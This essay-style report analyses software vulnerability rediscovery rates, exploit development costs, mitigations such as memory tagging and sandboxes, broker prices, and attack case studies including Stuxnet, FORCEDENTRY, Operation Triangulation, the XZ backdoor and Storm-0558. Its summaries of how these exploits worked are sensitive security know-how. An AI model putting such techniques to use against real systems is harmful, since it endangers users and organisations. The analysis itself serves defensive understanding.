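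*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found much more overlap in a set of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7 percent had been reported by two different parties. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. An earlier study by Andy Ozment, based on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, found a rate of just under 8 percent.

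Duplicates are easy to miscount. The first version of *Taking Stock*, published in July 2017, estimated that 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. Herr and colleagues then found that many of the duplicates in Chrome's database were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or several reports from one person. They rechecked the records by hand and published lower rates that October.

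The gap between the two studies is wider than it looks from the 5.7 and 12.7 percent figures, because RAND's figure covers a whole year. More than 60 percent of Chrome's rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. At least 6 percent of Chrome's flaws were therefore rediscovered within one month, while fewer than 1 percent of the flaws in RAND's collection were rediscovered within three months.

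Much of this gap probably comes from the kinds of flaws in each study. Chrome's records include many that are fairly easy to find, and many people search the browser at once, often with similar tools, because Google pays for reports. RAND's research group wanted flaws it could keep using, so it had reason to look where others did not. Herr and colleagues also counted a second report to the software's maker, whereas RAND could count only discoveries that became public. If a foreign intelligence agency found one of the 207 flaws and kept quiet, the 5.7 percent does not include that discovery. Chrome's rate may be too low as well, since people stop reporting a flaw once Google has fixed it.

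A leak of hacking tools from the National Security Agency offers a small check on RAND's figure. Someone else had already discovered one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak and used it in attacks. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on this 20 percent rate, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its collection leaked.

AI tools have probably raised these rates, since many people now run the same few models on the same code. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which AI systems try to find known flaws again. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could find CVEs that AI had originally discovered, and made the task easier by giving them the files that contained the flaws. The runs together found most of the CVEs, though no single run did. Splitting the runs among different models found more than repeating one model, because the flaws that each model misses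 only partly overlap. In *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests AI agents on mobile apps, all the agent configurations together found 19 of 24 known vulnerabilities.

The results were weaker on harder flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six bugs associated with Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model initially available only to selected partners. Each model had three attempts per bug. GPT-5.5 found three bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Newer models would presumably find more.

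These results can't be compared with RAND's 5.7 percent, because that would require a collection of secret flaws and a record of how many of them outsiders found each year. But when one AI system has found a flaw, others can often find it too, at least if someone points them to the right file. This makes it riskier to assume that a flaw will stay secret for 90 days. It also makes capture-recapture harder to interpret, because a large overlap between two AI systems' findings could mean either that few flaws remain or that both systems miss the same ones.

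### Two arguments that flaws never run out

Spring tries to answer the question with an argument based on Rice's theorem, without counting vulnerabilities. The theorem builds on Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stopping if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this result from stopping to other properties of a program's behaviour, such as freedom from vulnerabilities.

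Spring concludes that there are always more vulnerabilities to find, and compares this to being "dense" in the mathematical sense. Fractions are dense because there is always another fraction between any two, whereas whole numbers are sparse.

Spring argues that the limited memory of real computers does not make it feasible to check every state a program can reach. A program connected to a network or a keyboard can go on reading and writing without limit, and even an isolated program of modest size has far too many possible states to check. This is a good argument against trying to test everything, but a programmer can still prove something about a particular program without a method that works for all programs. For instance, a proof that a server's heartbeat reply never contains more than the sender transmitted rules out Heartbleed in that code. Spring accepts that specialised tools are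 good at finding particular properties in particular kinds of system.

Spring's argument also leaves out design flaws, which can make a program insecure even when it matches its specification. These flaws make the practical conclusion more plausible.

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) present a program that has infinitely many vulnerabilities. The program, Vulnerability Factory, is 622 lines long and starts with 11 deliberate flaws. Each run adds a module with five more, so it has 11 + 5k flaws after k runs (5,011 after a thousand), and the number of runs is unlimited. Each module is a separate component that can be fixed independently, so they argue that every flaw would qualify for its own identifier under the CVE rules.

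Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate several objections to their proof. One is that all the modules repeat the same few mistakes, so each mistake should count only once. They answer that the CVE rules also count by component, and that each module needs a slightly different exploit because the sizes of its memory areas differ. Another objection is that the program's counter must run out, which would cap the total at about 10.7 billion. They reply that the proof concerns an idealised machine with an unlimited counter, and that 10.7 billion is already more than anyone could manage. A third objection is that they simply built a machine for making flaws. They respond that the proof is "existential, not causal", so it doesn't matter where the flaws come from.

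The proof shows that a program can have an unlimited number of vulnerabilities under one reasonable way of counting. It does not resolve the debate over whether vulnerabilities are dense or sparse, although Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos say it does. That debate is about how much each fix reduces the number of flaws an attacker can use. Deleting the part of the Vulnerability Factory that writes new modules would prevent all its future flaws at once, so by that standard it is one of the easiest programs to repair.

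The factory has infinitely many vulnerabilities only because it keeps adding code to itself. A particular release of a browser or an operating system has a fixed amount of code, with a limited number of places where a programmer could make a separate fix. If we count vulnerabilities by fixes, the release must have a finite number. Both arguments are compatible with ten vulnerabilities being left or ten thousand.

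## From a flaw to a working exploit

An attacker who has found a vulnerability still has to turn it into an exploit that works on someone else's machine, and most vulnerabilities never become working exploits. The attacker must be able to send input that reaches the faulty code. The resulting failure must give the attacker some useful control, and the exploit must work despite the protections around the program.

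The RAND study by Ablon and Bogart gives examples of flaws that attackers can't exploit. A program may contain a buffer overflow, where it writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, but in code that no input can reach. Another program may fail to check which folder a requested file is in, but if the file's location is fixed, an attacker's input can't change it.

The exploit developers RAND interviewed gave very different estimates of how many bugs become useful exploits. One put the share at 0.5 to 1 percent, others at 15 to 20 or 25 to 30 percent. Another said it could reach 50 percent, but this researcher used a search method that turned up fewer useless bugs and tried to exploit every bug it found. Much of the spread probably comes from what each person counted, since a fuzzer produces many worthless crashes, unlike an expert reading the code.

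An exploit that works in the laboratory can fail on a real target, where other programs are running and memory is arranged differently. Two exploits in RAND's collection took two years or more to build because their developers could not make them reliable.

### What the main mitigations do

An exploit mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to use. The best-known ones deal with memory errors.

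With non-executable memory, the operating system marks the regions that hold data, and the processor will not run anything stored there. An attacker can no longer send instructions disguised as input and have the program run them, and must instead misuse code that the program already contains.

Address randomisation loads the parts of a program at different places in memory each time it starts. An exploit often depends on knowing where certain code or data is, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. The attacker may therefore need another flaw that reveals the contents of memory, as Heartbleed did.

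Control-flow checks protect the order in which a program runs its code by testing the destination of a jump before the program makes it. Programs jump to addresses they stored earlier, and an attacker who overwrites one of these can choose what runs next. In Apple's version, introduced in its 2018 chips, each protected address carries a signature, and a forged address fails the check.

Memory tagging gives each block of memory a secret tag, and the processor allows access only to requests that carry the same tag. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) explains how this catches two common errors. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a program that runs past the end of one block causes a mismatch. A block also gets a new tag when the program reuses it, so code that uses an old reference to the block causes a mismatch too. The operating system can then shut the program down. A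 server with tagged memory should therefore have crashed on a 64-kilobyte Heartbleed request before leaking any data, including its keys. The attacker could still have interrupted the service.

None of these protections helps much against a mistake in a program's logic, such as a missing permission check. RAND analysed the lifetimes of 127 exploits, 28 percent of which used logic flaws.

Attackers also adapt. Before 2007, most of the memory exploits in RAND's collection attacked the stack, the region where a program keeps track of the functions it is running. When software makers added protections there, the exploit developers moved to the heap, a more complicated region that had fewer protections at the time. By 2010 the heap had more protections too. RAND found no change over this period in how fast they produced memory exploits.

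Apple believes its new system, which combines memory tagging with stricter rules for arranging memory, will have a larger effect. An attacker who loses one memory flaw can usually substitute another, but Apple's own attack team could not rebuild earlier real-world exploit chains against the new protections, even with new flaws. Older iPhones lack the hardware for tagging.

In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of its type to get past these protections on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. According to the company, as quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, the exploit used two vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary user's account to full control, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and build the exploit. The attack starts with a program already running on the Mac, so it would be only the last part of a remote break-in. It shows that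 memory errors remain usable on the new hardware, though it doesn't refute Apple's test of the older chains.

### Why a sandbox forces the attacker to find another flaw

A sandbox runs risky code in a process that has very few permissions. Browsers use one for the code that displays web pages, because that code is so complex that its makers expect it to contain flaws. To read the user's messages or install anything, an attacker who takes over this process still needs another flaw, either in the operating system or in the channels the process uses to request services from the rest of the browser. Apple has removed thousands of these channels from its browser engine's page-display process, so attackers have fewer places to look for that flaw.

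Apple's rewards for reported flaws rise with the same steps. According to *A major evolution of Apple Security Bounty* (Apple, 2025), an exploit that stays inside the browser's sandbox earns a relatively small sum, while one that also escapes the sandbox can earn up to $300,000. A researcher who then runs unapproved code with any permissions they choose can earn $1 million.

### The arithmetic of a chain

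Suppose an attack has three stages, such as taking over the page-display process, escaping the sandbox and gaining control of the operating system. If the attacker has a 50 percent chance of solving each stage within a year, and the stages are independent, the chance of solving all three is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent.

If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing each of three stages, the chance of completing the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent. At 90 percent per stage, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73 percent, which is almost six times as high. An improvement that looks modest when someone tests each stage separately can therefore make a large difference to the whole attack. The same multiplication helps a defender who makes just one stage very hard. With two stages at 90 percent and one at 10 percent, the attacker succeeds about 8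 percent of the time.

Having more flaws available also raises the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker has two independent ways to complete each stage, each with a 50 percent chance of working, the chance of completing a stage rises to 75 percent and the chance of completing the three-stage chain rises to 42 percent.

In practice, the stages are rarely independent, because the same people and tools work on all of them. Suppose a chain has three stages, and half of all attackers are experts with a 90 percent chance at each stage, while the other half are novices with a 10 percent chance. The average chance per stage is 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives a 12.5 percent chance of completing the chain. The actual average is (0.729 + 0.001) / 2, or 36.5 percent. If solving one stage meant solving them all, three layers of defense would stop no more attackers than one.

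Dependence can also work against the attacker, because the parts of a chain have to fit together. A flaw that gives control of a process for an instant is no use if the next step needs that control for a minute. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of solving each of three stages, but the solutions fit together only half the time, the overall chance drops from 73 to about 36 percent. Apple reports that its new protections leave attackers with fragile chains, where breaking one step often makes most of the others useless.

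A chain is also harder to keep working than a single exploit, because it fails if any flaw it needs is fixed. If a chain needs three flaws, and each independently has a 6 percent chance of being fixed in a given year, the chain has a 17 percent chance of failing that year.

### Time and labour in RAND's collection

Ablon and Bogart's RAND figures are the best historical evidence on how long exploits take to build. The median time from discovering a vulnerability to having a fully working exploit was 22 days. Nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less, and 10 percent took more than 90 days. Finding the vulnerability took longer, about a month on average by the developers' estimates.

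RAND used these times to estimate the labour cost of an exploit. A developer with a salary of $150,000 costs an employer about $210,000 a year, or $805 per working day. Thirty calendar days of searching and 22 of building come to about 37 working days, so one exploit costs roughly $30,000 in labour.

That figure leaves out equipment and, more importantly, failed attempts. If one attempt in four succeeded and the failures took as long, the labour cost per working exploit would be $120,000. One group told RAND that it had been examining a single product for 18 months.

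RAND estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its vulnerability became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Most of the vulnerabilities were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends on a statistical model that assumes a constant risk of discovery. RAND's data came from one supplier, and the exploits that supplier had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. All the figures date from before AI systems could help find vulnerabilities.

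### What buyers offer and pay

According to RAND, most exploits sold to governments in 2017 cost between $50,000 and $100,000, and iPhone chains rarely reached $1 million. Offers for complete phone chains are now several times higher. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* (2026) lists early 2026 offers from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that buys exploits for institutional clients. The table below compares these offers with Apple's rewards and with prizes from Pwn2Own, a TrendAI contest in which researchers attack fully patched products and the makers then fix the flaws.

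| Target | Crowdfense's offer | Reward or prize for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, no action by the user | $5–7 million | $2 million from Apple, over $5 million with bonuses |
| Android phone, no action by the user | $5 million | – |
| Safari on a phone, one click | $2.5–3.5 million | Up to $1 million from Apple |
| Chrome on a phone, one click | $2–3 million | – |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | $85,000–200,000 at Pwn2Own 2024 |
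| Firefox on a desktop computer | $300,000 | $85,000–200,000 at Pwn2Own 2024 |
| Cisco or Fortinet router or firewall | $100,000 | – |
| D-Link or Netgear home router | $50,000 | $3,000–25,000 at Pwn2Own 2024 |

Apple doubled its top reward in late 2025 and quadrupled its reward for a one-click attack. Google's record payment was $605,000, for a chain of five Android flaws in 2022, according to ForkLog. Crowdfense's highest offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

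*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) compares the prices brokers advertise for exploits with the prices they pay, and estimates that they have usually paid 30 to 70 percent of the advertised maximum. Its main example is Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had raised its public offer for phone exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million, as SecurityWeek reported. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole eight of the company's hacking tools and sold them to this broker. The contracts were worth $4 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, but according to the compilation, Williams received $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per tool.

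This is less than 1 percent of the advertised maximum and far outside the compilation's range, probably because the goods were different. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) describes them as exploit components, whereas the $20 million was for a complete phone chain. A thief is also in a poor position to bargain. Although the case is good evidence that such sales happen, it is a weak guide to what a phone chain costs.

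### Prices and scarcity

Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price and that its value depends on what a particular buyer can do with it. A bare defect, a building block for an exploit, a complete exploit chain and lasting access to a target all have different prices. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller sold a flaw in the Linux kernel to a US government agency for $50,000. The agency had first offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and another agency had offered $10,000, so the price varied even though the flaw was equally scarce in all three cases.

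Demand probably also explains much of the price gap between Chrome and Firefox exploits. Crowdfense offers five times as much for a desktop Chrome chain as for a Firefox one, and Chrome has far more users to spy on. Offers for router exploits are low, even though a single exploit for such a device has given attackers access to hundreds of organisations, as TrendAI points out.

Prices also fall. In 2019 the broker Zerodium cut its offer for an iPhone exploit chain by $500,000, putting it below the $2.5 million it offered for an Android chain. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggested that Android's security might be improving faster. The price list doesn't show whether that was the reason or whether sellers had more iPhone chains to offer.

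Still, when the same broker offers at least fifty times as much for an iPhone exploit chain as for a way into a Cisco router, some of the difference must reflect difficulty. Complete iPhone chains that are reliable and secret are scarce, as are the people who can build them, though the individual flaws may be plentiful. If AI systems take over more of the building, prices could drop sharply even if the software has no more flaws than before.

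### An affordable zero-day for almost any target

RAND concluded from its cost estimate that a serious attacker "can always get an affordable zero-day" for nearly every target. In *To Burn or Not to Burn*, Geer and Callas (2017) quoted this approvingly and compared it to the fact that no human is immune to every disease. Elsewhere in the same study, RAND used the less certain wording "can likely get".

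The evidence supports the weaker version. The $30,000 estimate comes from the successes of one expert group, and RAND did not pick a range of targets and check how many of them an attacker could break. The study also attributes the high price of exploits partly to a "lack of supply", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a buyer can always get one. A zero-day is also often only one part of a working attack. For example, a flaw in a phone's browser does not by itself give an attacker control of the phone.

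The claim holds up well for routers and firewalls, since $100,000 is a small expense for any government and for many criminal groups, but less well for a current iPhone. In 2013 the National Security Agency had a budget of $25.1 million for secretly buying vulnerabilities, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. At Crowdfense's present offers, that would buy three to five iPhone chains a year, assuming anyone had them to sell. A large intelligence agency can afford that, but most attackers can't.

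Most attackers don't need a zero-day. Ablon and Bogart note that most attacks use flaws that are already public, and that deceptive emails often need no flaw. The high price of a phone exploit chain therefore does little to protect an organisation that leaves its firewall unpatched.

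## How well-funded attackers have broken hardened targets

Governments, and the companies that sell them hacking tools, can usually pay for whatever an attack needs. Investigators have published reconstructions of some of their attacks, with enough detail to show which protection the victims relied on and how the attackers got past it. Five of these attacks each used a different way in: a removable drive, an old image format, an undocumented chip feature, a volunteer programmer and a seven-year-old cryptographic key.

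### A plant with no internet connection

Stuxnet was a self-copying program built to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Operators normally keep the control systems of such plants off the internet, a precaution called an air gap. But engineers still have to use ordinary Windows machines to program the controllers, the small computers that run valves and motors.

According to *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Stuxnet probably entered its target on an infected removable drive, from which it ran automatically. It spread across the local network and looked for computers with the Siemens software used to program industrial controllers. It then changed the controllers' code and hid the changes. Stuxnet exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, two to spread and two to gain more permissions. It also carried valid digital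 signatures, because the attackers had obtained the signing certificates of two hardware companies, probably by theft.

Others already knew about two of the four flaws. Other malware had used one of them in November 2008, and a security magazine had published details of another in April 2009, 17 months before Microsoft fixed it.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) examines what Stuxnet did at the plant. Iran's centrifuges broke often, so the plant had a protection system that closed valves around a failing centrifuge and released excess gas pressure. An early version of Stuxnet took over this system's controllers, each of which could manage up to 984 centrifuges. The plant's own program then ran only when the malicious code allowed it, and the attackers could raise the pressure until it damaged the rotors. A later, much simpler version changed the rotors' speed instead.

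In 2007, someone uploaded a copy of the early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. No antivirus company understood what it was, and Stuxnet became publicly known only in June 2010. It is still unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner points out that nobody knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors saw at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

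Falliere and colleagues guessed that five to ten core developers had worked on Stuxnet for about six months. At the $210,000 a year that RAND assumed for an exploit developer, their labor would have cost between $525,000 and $1.05 million. The full cost was surely much higher, since this estimate leaves out the testers and managers, the industrial equipment for a replica of the plant, and the spying that revealed the plant's design.

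Langner thinks that people who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps, antivirus software and patches misunderstood the attack. This slightly understates the value of air gaps. Because the attackers could not count on sending commands to the target machines, they had to build every function into the program and let it copy itself from machine to machine. The copies spread beyond their targets, and by September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran, which must have made discovery more likely.

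### Two attacks on iPhones

A phone has to process every message that arrives, even if its owner never clicks on a suspicious link. In iOS 14, released in September 2020, Apple moved much of this processing into a sandbox called BlastDoor. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021), in *FORCEDENTRY*, suspect that BlastDoor made useless an exploit belonging to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. They also suspect that NSO developed its next exploit, FORCEDENTRY, in response. Their research group, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, recovered a copy from a Saudi activist's phone.

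FORCEDENTRY came in through a feature that makes animated GIFs loop forever. As Beer and Groß (2021) of Google's Project Zero explain, the phone first copied any incoming image whose name ended in ".gif", outside BlastDoor. Apple's programmers probably meant only to copy the file, but the function they used decoded the image and drew it again. The decoder also identified the format from the file's contents rather than its name. Anyone who could send a message could therefore reach the code for more than 20 image formats, probably hundreds of thousands of lines.

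NSO's "GIF" was a PDF that contained an image in JBIG2, a 1990s format for compressing scanned pages. The decoder added up the number of symbols in the image with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after 4,294,967,295. If the true total is 4,294,967,300, the counter shows 4, so the decoder sets aside memory for four items and then starts writing billions.

That would normally just crash the program. The attackers arranged the memory so that the writing stopped early, after it had changed the recorded size of the page. The decoder then treated a large area of other memory as part of the page. JBIG2 has no scripting language, but it can combine parts of a page with logical operations such as AND and XOR, which are enough to perform any computation. The attackers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer inside the image decoder to prepare the next step.

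The decoder ran in its own sandbox, and Beer and Groß (2022) describe how the exploit escaped it. The decoder could contact a process that manages the phone's mobile connection, and that process accepted almost any kind of object in certain requests. The attackers sent it a stored query that could call other functions on the phone. Apple had added a check to stop such queries from running, but the attackers wrapped theirs in another type of object, whose code marked the query as safe and ran it. This stage did not rely on a memory error, so signed addresses and memory tagging would not have stopped it. According to 9to5Mac, Beer and Groß told *Wired* that many security experts had considered this kind of attack on phones a solved problem.

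SecurityWeek (2021) reported that the exploit appeared eight months after BlastDoor. Marczak and colleagues believe that NSO had been using it since at least February 2021, within about five months of iOS 14's release, which would make the gap shorter. Citizen Lab first described the exploit publicly in August 2021, in a report on the hacking of activists in Bahrain. On 7 September, Citizen Lab sent Apple the files from the Saudi activist's phone, and Apple fixed the flaw six days later. Nobody outside NSO knows what the exploit cost to develop, but Crowdfense currently offers $5–7 million for a comparable chain, which gives some idea of its value.

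Operation Triangulation, another attack by invisible iMessage, targeted iPhones on the office network of Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Kaspersky researchers Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) call it the most sophisticated attack chain they have seen. It used four zero-days. The first was in a font-drawing instruction from the early 1990s, and another, in the core of the operating system, let the attackers read and write the phone's physical memory.

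Recent iPhones have a hardware protection designed to keep the most sensitive memory out of reach in this situation. The attackers bypassed it with a feature of the chip that Apple's software never used. If a program wrote some data, an address and a matching check value to certain hardware registers, the chip wrote the data to that address despite the protection. Larin and colleagues searched Apple's software and its published source code but found nothing that showed how to use these registers. They don't know how the attackers learned about them, and doubt that experimenting alone would have been enough.

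They conclude that advanced hardware protections are "useless" against a sophisticated attacker as long as some other hardware feature can bypass them. This conclusion seems too strong. The protection forced the attackers to find one more flaw, of a kind very few people could have found, and Apple could then fix it by blocking access to the registers.

Kaspersky noticed the attack in 2023, when its staff saw suspicious traffic from several phones on the company's Wi-Fi. The oldest traces were from 2019 (Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, 2023), so the campaign had run for about four years. The attackers must have updated their tools, because the chain Larin and colleagues analysed also worked on chips that Apple introduced in 2022. The cost of the attack is unknown.

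### A trusted maintainer

Guido named the remote-login program OpenSSH as an example of software with few flaws. In 2024, somebody nearly gained access to OpenSSH servers around the world without finding a flaw in the program.

The attackers went through XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files. Several versions of Linux modify the OpenSSH login server to report its status to another part of the system. This change also loads the XZ compression library into the server, where code in the library can interfere with logins.

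One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about the project's slow pace and pressed Collin to share control. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the releases. Version 5.6.0, released in February 2024, contained a backdoor that let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in. Jia Tan had hidden it in files that looked like test data. Part of the script that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the public code repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

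Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and traced the delay to the library. He published the discovery on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release, when the backdoor had reached mostly test and fast-moving versions of Linux. The operation had taken more than two years of patient work but did not require a rare flaw. Nobody has identified the attackers, but many people suspect a government, mainly because of that patience.

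Even a thorough search for accidental mistakes in XZ Utils would not have protected anyone from the backdoor, which an attacker added deliberately in February 2024.

### A signing key from 2016

When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, which is data that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can make a valid token for any user without a password.

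In 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to an official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

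Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys in one list without properly updating the software meant to tell them apart. As a result, the email service accepted the key for government accounts too.

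The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the earliest access Microsoft identified. The attackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The department detected them with an alert its own staff had written, which used a log of who had opened which mailbox. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

The theft of the key may have gone unnoticed for much longer. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer, and by March 2024 still did not know how or when it had happened. It suspects a connection with a 2021 intrusion but has produced no specific evidence for one. In that intrusion, Storm-0558 compromised the device of an engineer at a company that Microsoft then bought, and got into Microsoft's corporate network when Microsoft gave the engineer access.

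The Cyber Safety Review Board judged the intrusion preventable, partly because other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It also noted that cloud providers do not always publish a CVE for a flaw in their own systems if customers don't need to act. Flaws like the one in Microsoft's token check may therefore be missing from every count of known vulnerabilities.

### Going around the strongest layer

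In all five cases, the attackers bypassed the victim's best protection. Storm-0558 did not break Microsoft's cryptography, and NSO exploited the image code that Apple had kept outside BlastDoor.

Suppose an exploit chain has three stages that must all succeed. The attacker has a 50 percent chance at two of them and a 1 percent chance at the third, where the defender has invested most, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.25 percent. If the attacker can also bypass the third stage 30 percent of the time, the overall chance rises to 7.5 percent, thirty times as high. Further strengthening the third stage would then barely reduce the attacker's chance.

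Attackers often got in by exploiting something the target already trusted. Windows accepted the hardware companies' certificates, Linux distributors trusted the maintainer of the XZ compression library, and Microsoft trusted a laptop that came with an acquisition. Code flaws still mattered in most of the cases, and the attackers usually needed several. But a defender looking only for code flaws would have missed the theft of the signing key and the entire XZ operation.

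### Ninety zero-days in 2025

These five famous cases may not be representative, so a broader count is useful. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 90 vulnerabilities that attackers used in 2025 before a patch was available. Google had counted 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

Of the 90, 43 were in products for businesses, the highest number and the highest share (48 percent) that Google has recorded. Of those 43, 21 were in security and networking products such as firewalls. These devices connect directly to the internet and have wide access to the network behind them, but most cannot run the detection software that companies install on their computers. Many of their flaws were basic, such as a failure to check input or permissions.

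For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors such as NSO than to governments' own espionage groups. Governments are the vendors' main customers, so the distinction is mostly about who supplies the exploit. Among the espionage groups, those linked to China used the most, at least 10 of the 90 (11 percent). Google attributed none to North Korea, down from five in 2024. It attributed nine, or 10 percent, to financially motivated criminal groups.

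The 2025 attacks also tended to bypass strong defenses. Every browser sandbox escape that Google identified relied on a flaw in the operating system or the graphics chip's software, rather than a general break of the browser's own sandbox. Some attackers avoided long exploit chains. One exploit for Samsung phones used a single memory flaw in a service that scans the owner's pictures. The service had no sandbox, and its image library lacked control-flow checks. The attackers did not gain control of the phone, but they could read all its photos and videos, which may have been all they wanted.

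A chain for SonicWall's remote-access appliances, which Google obtained in late 2025, is a good example of how little of an attack has to be new. It had three steps:

- The attackers made themselves a login token as the built-in administrator, using a flaw that SonicWall had patched in January 2025.
- They ran commands through a flaw in the way the appliance read data sent back to it by a browser. SonicWall had fixed this one in March 2024 without announcing it or assigning a CVE.
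- They gained full control through a zero-day in an internal service that accepted requests only from the appliance itself. By then the attackers were already on the appliance.

An administrator who followed the CVE lists would have had no particular reason to install the March 2024 update quickly. The internal service was safe only as long as every other part of the appliance was. SonicWall fixed it by making the service check that a file had a valid signature before running it.

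Attackers can also use what they steal in one breach to carry out the next. In a 2025 campaign that Google links to China, attackers targeted technology companies' internal documents, possibly including source code, which they could search for new flaws in those companies' products. Investigators connect Storm-0558 to a similar theft in 2011, when attackers took secret keys from RSA, whose login devices tens of millions of people used.

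### Attacks that nobody recorded

These cases and counts don't show how likely an attack on a hardened target is to succeed, because attackers don't publish their failures and the total number of attempts is unknown. For example, 100 successful attacks on some type of system would mean a success rate of 50 percent if there were 200 attempts, but 0.5 percent if there were 20,000.

Many successful attacks are missing from the record too. FORCEDENTRY deleted the file that had delivered it, and the Triangulation attackers removed their messages and checked each victim's identity before sending the later stages. The investigators who uncovered the public cases were unusually well placed or unusually curious. Kaspersky monitors networks as part of its business, the State Department had paid for the extra log, and Freund investigated a half-second delay. Even Citizen Lab, which examined the activist's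 phone in March 2021, recognised the FORCEDENTRY files only when it re-examined the backup months later. Public cases therefore probably over-represent attackers who made a mistake and victims with good monitoring.

Trends in the counts are hard to read for the same reason. The number of zero-days can rise because phones have become harder to break, since each attack then needs more flaws. Google's count of zero-days in mobile devices rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, but several of the chains found in 2025 needed three or more flaws, and researchers recovered more complete chains than before. If every attack in 2025 had needed three flaws, the 15 zero-days would have made only five attacks, fewer than the nine possible in 2024 if each flaw had worked alone.

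Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser hardening works, but add that attackers have become better at hiding. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

One successful attack proves that a protection can fail, so the five cases show that neither an air gap nor a sandbox puts a system out of reach. They are not evidence that a well-funded attacker can always get in.

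### Defences that held or raised the price

The best-known defence that might stop such attacks is Apple's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off many of the features spyware uses, including most types of message attachment. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (September 2023) reported another NSO attack that needed no action from the user and worked on fully updated iPhones. Citizen Lab believed that Lockdown Mode would block it. Kaspersky's researchers thought the setting would "most probably" help against Triangulation as well. Few people turn the setting on, and these are informed judgements about only two attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well it would stop an exploit designed to get past it.

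BLASTPASS also suggests how long a repair lasts. After FORCEDENTRY, Apple moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor and restricted what stored queries could do. Two years later NSO had a new chain, and one of the two flaws Apple fixed in response was again in its image-handling code (Beer 2025, *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*). Apple's changes made NSO's earlier exploit unusable, and replacing it presumably took a good deal of work, but NSO stayed in business.

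Some protections limited attacks that otherwise succeeded. The Triangulation spyware could not survive a restart, most likely because of restrictions in iOS, so the attackers had to reinfect the phone after each restart. Each reinfection was another chance for someone to notice the traffic.

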